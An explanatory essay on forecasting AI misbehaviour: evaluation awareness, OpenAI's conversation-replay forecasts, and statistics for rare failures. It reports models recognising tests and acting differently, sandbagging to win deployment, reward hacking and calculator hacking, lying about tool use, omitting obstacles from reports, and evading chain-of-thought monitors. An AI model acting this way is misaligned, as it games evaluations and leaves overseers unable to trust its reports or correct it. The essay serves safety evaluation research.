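One test checks whether a coding agent heeds a warning it comes across in the middle of a long task. The six OpenAI models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in this test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

The likely explanation is that the models often recognised a test but misunderstood its purpose. Agents also face tests of whether they can resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In those tests, agents should ignore unexpected instructions. Agents succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist an injection, and 46.1% overall.

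Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents only that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right objective or the wrong one shifted their success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, which matched test cases to real ones only approximately. It also suggests that a single value of $p$ is too crude, because a model may behave quite differently depending on what kind of test it recognises.

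Researchers at OpenAI found a related result by training a model on artificial documents about tasks that an agent couldn't complete without secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the documents said that graders rewarded completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The model's honesty in later alignment tests depended on what it had come to believe the grader rewarded.

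Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme example from Anthropic. In August 2026, the company's researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible, so that cheating was rewarded. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help by telling it in a prompt that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A conventional alignment test with an obvious grader might therefore make this model look much more dangerous to ordinary users than it is, though the test would also reveal a fault that matters wherever the model thinks it is being graded.

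### Comparing what models say in tests and in use

Few developers have the resources to run all these experiments on every model. A simpler check, used by Williams and colleagues, is to compare how often the model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use. A much higher rate in evaluations is a reason to think that the model treats them differently from real use, and to trust their results less. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested at least 67 times as often in its alignment tests as in real conversations.

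But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* warns that rates of stated awareness may not be reliable. Suppose the model in the earlier invented example mentions the test in only half the cases where it recognises it, and behaves the same way whether it mentions it or not. A tester who discards every transcript that mentions a test keeps 60% of all transcripts, and in two thirds of those the model has still recognised the test. The misbehaviour rate in the remaining transcripts is about 0.73%, which is closer than 0.48% to the true rate of 1.9% but still well below it.

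There is some evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of tests influenced its behaviour even when the model didn't mention it. The company also said in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

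In a scenario that pushes o3 to falsify records, OpenAI found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The later training may have taught the model to behave well for good reasons, or it may have taught the model to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI says it is still working on how to tell these apart. Training a model directly not to mention tests would make the problem worse, since the model could still recognise tests but leave no evidence that it had.

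### When recognition does no harm

Recognising a test does not distort the result if the model would have done the same thing anyway, which is a reasonable assumption for many tests of ability. GPT-5.2's detector labelled nearly every mathematics and coding test as a test, but a mathematics problem has the same answer in a test and in real use.

The exception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. According to Kumari, Anthropic thinks a model might do this to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce the monitoring it faces. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 learned that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its deployment, and the released version misbehaved in 10.8% of runs.

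Some evidence about alignment tests is also reassuring. In many of OpenAI's alignment scenarios, o3 often reasoned about the grader during training, yet its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose, so this reasoning didn't stop the tests from revealing misbehaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so evaluation awareness explained only part of its improvement.

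But OpenAI's work on metagaming raises a problem that equal recognition rates wouldn't solve. A model may behave well, both in tests and in use, because it expects to be monitored. Its test results would then predict its behaviour well in most real conversations, but poorly when it believes nobody is watching. For example, it might infer from a customer's strict privacy rules that no one will log its actions.

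A finding that recognition is harmless may also not hold for newer models, which are better at detecting tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, that better detection could lead it to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the newer model is also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, which makes its stated awareness a less reliable measure of whether it recognises a test.

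Behaviour can change just as quickly. Days before the Fable 5.2 experiment, peralice published a post saying that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. That was a fair description of Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53% when peralice added the same line about a benchmark.

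## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test hard to recognise by building it from real conversations. In deployment simulation, they take conversations that users had with an existing model, have an unreleased model write the next answer, and measure how often it misbehaves. They use this rate to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. A bank might similarly run a new fraud filter on last month's payments before switching it on.

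Williams and colleagues tried this at OpenAI on the GPT-5 series, then compared the forecasts with what the models did in use. Few other studies measure predictive validity directly. The results are encouraging in some ways but weaker than the headline figures suggest.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They delete everything after the chosen message in each conversation, and the unreleased model writes the next answer. Because the choice is random, routine requests turn up about as often as they do in real use, and the researchers don't have to guess which requests will cause trouble.

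The replay stops after one answer because the user's next recorded message was a reply to the old model and may make no sense after a different answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't already being tracked, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each kind they write a grader, which is a set of instructions telling a language model what to look for. They then freeze the graders, because changing the instructions could raise or lower the measured rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The share of answers that each grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.

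After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the direction they forecast, and how close each forecast was to the actual rate.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but limits what it can show. If a grader misses half of a model's lies both times, the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore tests whether replay predicts the failures that the graders will flag. OpenAI had validated them for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

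### The conversations and the rival forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded conversations from business accounts, OpenAI staff and software that calls the models directly, as well as any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore apply best to ordinary consumer chat.

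The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a web search. The researchers forecast the rate of each behaviour for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gave them 60 rates to compare with outcomes.

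As one comparison, the researchers also made forecasts from a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses for launch decisions. These are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so models fail on them far more often than in normal use. To turn a model's score on these prompts into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of the scores and real failure rates of only three earlier models, which is a small number for a fit. This method covers only nine kinds of harmful content.

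The other baseline was the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. This requires no testing of the new model, so a method that isn't more accurate is hard to justify as a way of forecasting rates.

### How to score a forecast

For most comparisons, Williams and colleagues use a symmetric error factor. If $r_1$ is the forecast and $r_2$ the rate in use, the error is

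$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

Forecasts of 5 and 20 cases per 100,000 answers are both off by a factor of 2 if the true rate is 10. A perfect forecast scores 1. To avoid dividing by zero when a behaviour never appears, the researchers replace the rate $K/N$, for $K$ cases in $N$ answers, with $(K+\tfrac{1}{2})/(N+1)$.

The error factor is easy to understand but awkward for statistical tests, so the main tests use a likelihood score instead. It measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate $p$,

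$$\text{NLL} = -\big(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big),$$

which the researchers divide by $N$. A lower score is better, and on average the best possible score goes to someone who forecasts the true rate.

The error factor counts a twofold error the same whether the behaviour is common or rare, but the likelihood score gives much more weight to common behaviours. For GPT-5.4, replay forecast the rate of extremist content better than assuming the rate would stay the same, but it forecast the rate of invented facts worse. Because invented facts are about 70 times as common, the loss in likelihood score on them was about 70 times as large as the gain on extremist content. This weighting makes sense if every case does similar harm, but a developer might care more about one case of helping a terrorist than about dozens of invented facts.

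### Which way the rates moved

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. In the 13 cases where replay could be compared with the difficult prompts, replay got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. When the researchers also included the kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts don't cover, replay was right 84% of the time.

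The gap between replay and the difficult prompts shrinks when small changes are included. Over all 27 comparable cases, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. This means that for changes smaller than 1.5, replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, so neither did much better than a coin flip. Small changes are harder to predict and usually matter less, so there's a good case for giving more weight to the large ones, but a developer learns which changes were large only after release.

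Extremist content also accounts for much of the gap. The difficult prompts produced no extremist answers from any of the four models, so they predicted no change in all three comparisons, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. Replay got all three right. Without extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 large changes and 17 of 24 changes overall, compared with 7 and 16 for the difficult prompts. Counting predictions of no change as wrong is reasonable, since a test that always returns zero can't detect a change. But replay's forecasts for extremism were all below 2 per 100,000 answers, and a sample of 200,000 answers would contain only a few cases at that rate, so some of its correct predictions may have been luck.

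### How close the rates were

Replay also forecasts how often a failure will occur. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.91, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

That is quite accurate for something so rare, but guessing that the rate will stay the same as the previous model's is about as accurate. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the median error is 1.47 for replay and 1.53 for that guess. The correlation is probably high largely because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others, which anyone could learn from the previous model.

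The rates below are cases per 100,000 answers. They include some of replay's best forecasts for GPT-5.4 and some of its worst.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
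| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled. Replay forecast this almost exactly, whereas assuming no change would have been badly wrong. In the bottom three rows of the table, replay forecast a fall but the rates rose.

Replay had a better likelihood score than assuming an unchanged rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. To test this average, the researchers took the difference in score for each behaviour and flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination. About two thirds of the combinations were at least as favourable to replay as the actual result ($p = 0.66$), so the study provides no evidence that replay forecasts rates better overall than assuming no change.

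Replay may still be useful despite this result. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which made a guess of no change more accurate. Where rates changed by at least 1.5, replay was closer than that guess for 8 of 11 behaviours. A few common behaviours also dominate the average. Excluding invented facts would have made the average favour replay, but excluding only calculator hacking, the worst miss, would not.

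### Forecasts revised after release

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests, which makes it much harder to pick a flattering analysis later. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and they filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. But a developer deciding whether to launch GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

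After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had made replay look better by comparison with other methods. They had miscalculated the forecasts from difficult prompts, which did better once corrected. They had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the forecast of an unchanged rate look worse than it was.

| Forecasts | Replay against unchanged rates | Replay against difficult prompts |
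|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better for 11 of 20, $p = 0.64$ | Better for 7 of 9, $p = 0.13$ |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better for 12 of 20, $p = 0.20$ | Better for 8 of 9, $p = 0.006$ |
| Final, after corrections | Better for 11 of 20, $p = 0.66$ | Better for 6 of 9, $p = 0.047$ |

The p-value for the final comparison with difficult prompts is just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The forecasts OpenAI actually had before release were not significantly more accurate than those of either rival method.

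The paper reports all of this, and most companies publish nothing comparable. Press coverage made the results look better than the paper did. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% accuracy for large changes (12 of 13) and the 54% for difficult prompts, but omits the comparison with unchanged rates.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking was a new fault in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as though it had done a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training in a way the designers didn't intend. Getting a sum right this way is fairly harmless, but a user who thinks the model has looked something up may trust the answer more than they should.

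Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1 and the only significant new one that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their automated audit found it when they later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1. Replay can therefore reveal a fault in the new model that never occurred in the original conversations. But the researchers call the result limited evidence. They already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and it was common enough to be fairly easy to find. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, though an audit of this size would miss a sufficiently rare one.

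Replay greatly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2. A developer who believed the forecast would have concluded that the fault was nearly gone, when its rate had roughly tripled.

An error of this size also makes the other forecasts harder to use. If replay predicts a sharp rise in some behaviour, the developer has to decide whether the model has got worse or the replay has gone wrong. OpenAI accepts that even occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy for release decisions.

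### Splitting the error

A replay forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, for instance if the browser tool works differently. It can also be wrong because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release.

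Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour when it replays conversations from GPT-5.2, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its rate when it replays its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left-hand side is the forecast's total error. The first factor on the right compares two replays in the same environment, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares replayed answers with real ones from the same model in the same period, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel. For example, if using old conversations doubles the forecast and the environment cuts it to a third, the forecast is two-thirds of the actual rate.

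For the worst forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replayed answers with different software from what runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since dealt with this. If they are right, that's good news, because a company can correct its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next year. Finding out how much the correction helped would require another round of forecasts, checked against use.

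The contribution of old conversations may also be larger for other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, so people probably used them in similar ways. Rates of misbehaviour for a single model often varied more from week to week than they changed when the next model arrived. The researchers had replayed conversations from a longer period, but conclude that replaying only the latest ones may be better. They add that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

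### Imitating an agent's tools

Replay is much harder for agents. A chatbot's answer depends mostly on the text it is given, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls (requests to open a file, run a program or fetch a page), and each result affects what it does next. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and it isn't safe to give an unreleased agent access to the live ones.

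Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. The unreleased GPT-5.5 took over for the final part of each task, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

The model that imitates the tools needs a lot of information to do it well. The researchers gave it the original record, so that it could return the same reply if the new agent made the same request as the old one. The record included real failures, such as a brief service outage, which are worth reproducing because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The researchers also gave the model a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run many commands, and a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and replies. It could read from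 live network services but not change anything on them.

To test whether the result was realistic, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same final stage and asked which was real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a big improvement, but it only shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, and a stronger model might. More reassuringly, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates close to those in real use, though OpenAI describes the match as "just about, within error bars". The replay also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The researchers give no figures for GPT-5.5 in real use, so this forecast for an agent remains unchecked.

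### Using public conversations

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Outsiders couldn't repeat the main study because its conversations are private, but they could run a replay on public ones, such as WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

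Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, though it still means choosing the wrong model more than a third of the time.

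In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both also worked on the main study, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That's accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that happens once in 500 answers from one that happens once in 50,000, but not to show whether a new model is twice as bad as the old one. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, so public conversations can expose a fault specific to one model.

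The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Raw errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of them, so the success with GPT-5.1 may not be typical. Forecasts for the six were probably worse because WildChat contains little work by agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

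Outside auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, presumably because the doubt often appears only in the reasoning.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned in the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misconduct. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

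Sheahan and Carroll don't know how to interpret this agreement. Ordinary chat may reveal something about how a model would behave when much more is at stake. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misconduct. They also admit that an OpenAI model used as a judge might favour other OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when they used a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

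### What replay can't see

Replay can only put a new model into situations that an older model has already been in. This is its main weakness, because the most important uses of a new model are often things people couldn't do before. For the first model good enough to manage a company's accounts, there will be few old conversations about managing accounts, and replaying more old conversations won't help. Giving a model new tools causes the same problem. Williams and colleagues warn that their results "should not be read as evidence of robustness" to sudden jumps in what a model has access to.

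Replaying conversations also misses failures that build up over a long interaction. The old model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model adds only one. If the new model tends to flatter users a little more with each message, or gradually weakens their judgement, one answer won't show much of this. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in July 2026 would have been even harder to test this way, because the records of earlier models would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

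Finally, the graders must be able to recognise the misbehaviour. For misaligned conduct, they read the model's chain of thought, which helps them tell a lie from an honest mistake. This will work less well if newer models get better at evading such monitoring, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in some tests. In its report on that model, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI also says it is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. If the graders miss such omissions both in the replay and after release, the forecast will match the observed rate, but both will be too low.

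## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a developer replays a million conversations with a new model and finds none in which it explains how to make a nerve agent. The developer can't tell from this test alone whether the model never does this or does it too rarely for a case to have turned up, but can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### What a clean test rules out

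Let $p$ be the chance that the model fails in any one conversation. Assume that the $n$ test conversations are independent of each other and representative of real use. The chance that none of them contains the failure is then $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit on $p$, find the value at which a clean test would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

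For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of a million conversations finds no failures, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per million. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit.

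A limit of 3 per million still allows 300 failures in 100 million conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a test of 1 million is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%,$$

so about nine tests in ten would miss it. In 100 million real conversations it would happen ten times on average, and the chance of it not happening at all is about 1 in 22,000. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million clean conversations.

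All this assumes that the graders recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

### The threshold in OpenAI's replay study

Graders who know what they are looking for may need only a single case to detect it. An unknown kind of misbehaviour is harder to find because auditors have to notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues therefore set a detection threshold in advance and predicted that real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 would contain no new kind of misalignment at or above it.

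They assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold $\theta$ is the lowest rate at which a failure would appear fewer than ten times with a probability of no more than 0.5%:

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N,\theta) < 10] \leq \frac{0.05}{10}.$$

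With about 700,000 sampled answers, $\theta$ is about 2.9 per 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only about one time in 200.

The audit found no new kind of failure, as predicted. But a kind of failure just below the threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion answers. The threshold is nearly seven times the rule-of-three limit for a sample of this size, because it requires ten cases instead of one and covers ten kinds of failure at once.

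The argument's weakest assumption is that the audit misses nothing this common. The audit has to pick out ten answers from 700,000 and detect that they have something in common. Apart from the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, there is little evidence that it can. If the audit needed 50 cases to detect a pattern, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 10 per 100,000.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

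Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A flight-critical part of a commercial aircraft should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 3,400 years.

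NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method avoids this problem. They considered reliability growth models, which use the record of failures during debugging to predict how reliable a program will become, and concluded that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing.

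Butler and Finelli also considered fault-tolerant software, where separate teams write several versions of a program so that one can work when another fails. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10 billion runs. But the teams may make the same mistake, for instance because the specification is ambiguous, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. The same problem arises when a developer multiplies a model's failure rate by the rate at which its safety classifier misses failures, because a strange enough request might get past both.

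Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that probabilistic testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that there are limits to what anyone can establish about software that needs it. Even after seeing a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely should give it only even odds of surviving the next 1,000.

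The other evidence these engineers accept is mostly mathematical. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, call for formal verification, meaning a proof that a design meets its specification. They want engineers to make such proofs feasible by designing systems with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways. Engineers can then measure how often the physical parts break and calculate the whole system's reliability, without estimating the rate of design errors by testing.

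Formal methods seem unlikely to work for a large language model, because nobody has a mathematical specification of a harmful answer and the model has billions of interacting parts. They look more promising for the software around the model, such as a sandbox that has to block every outgoing connection.

AI companies have one advantage over aircraft makers in gathering evidence, because a popular chatbot can have a billion conversations very quickly. But most of that evidence arrives after release, when a failure affects real users. It can justify keeping a model in service or giving more people access, but it comes too late to inform the original decision to release it.

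### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Testers can learn more from a test by asking the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

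Each prompt has its own probability of producing a failure, even if the tester has never seen it do so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. The paper uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts.

The method starts by estimating the elicitation probability $p_i$ of every test prompt and converting it to a score,

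$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i),$$

which rises as $p_i$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the worst flood in a century, says that the tails of many distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Under that assumption, if $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, then at high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

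They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For a use with $n$ prompts, they read off the score at which $S(\psi) = 1/n$ and convert it back to a probability.

A test that produces hardly any failures can be used to forecast a prompt that causes them regularly. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst prompt in 100 typically causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts ($10^{-4}$), and the worst in 1,000 once in 100 ($10^{-2}$). If the trend is a straight line, every tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should cause a failure about 10% of the time ($10^{-1}$), and the worst in 100,000 about 32% ($10^{-0.5}$).

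Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less work than sampling and judging whole answers. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

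The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. If most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. In many of these errors, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, so even a large factor may matter little in practice. The method did better at forecasting what share of prompts would exceed a fixed level of risk, with a typical error of a factor of six or seven.

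In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

Fitting a line to ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts are in the test. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. And nobody has checked the method at the scale where it would be most useful. The largest simulated deployments were up to 1,000 times bigger than the test, while a billion prompts is a million times bigger than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think this needs only a little more extrapolation on the graph, but a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended.

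### Looking for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a much simpler problem whose answer they could measure. They fed random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) to tiny language models and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They sampled more than 4 billion strings to find the true rates, and picked tokens whose rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

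One approach is importance sampling, which deliberately draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability under the skewed sampling, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes failure}]\right].$$

If an input normally turns up once in a million draws and the tester makes it turn up once in a hundred, each failure it causes counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the skewed sampling can reach every input that causes the failure. In practice, the sampling may miss a whole group of these inputs, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

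In the version that did best on the largest model, the program changes one token at a time and favours changes that make the target token more likely. It records how much more often it visits each string than normal sampling would, so that it can correct for the difference.

The other approach estimates the failure rate from the model's internal activity, without needing to observe a failure. Wu and Hilton recorded this activity just before the model chose its next token. They split each record into a part that pointed towards the target token and a part that held everything else, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real records into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the procedure guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.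 More samples improved the estimates only up to a point, which suggests that this assumption limited their accuracy.

On the largest model, which had four layers, the typical error (converted from the published squared errors) was a factor of about 5 for the best importance sampling method and 9 for the method based on internal activity. Both improved on always guessing the same well-chosen rate, which was wrong by a factor of about 14. These figures somewhat overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer wouldn't have those rates, since they are what the method is supposed to estimate.

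Parulekar and Liu also found that the search methods often estimate exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the method based on internal activity tends to overestimate. They propose another way to use internal activity, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance given the step before, the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance, but each step is easy to estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

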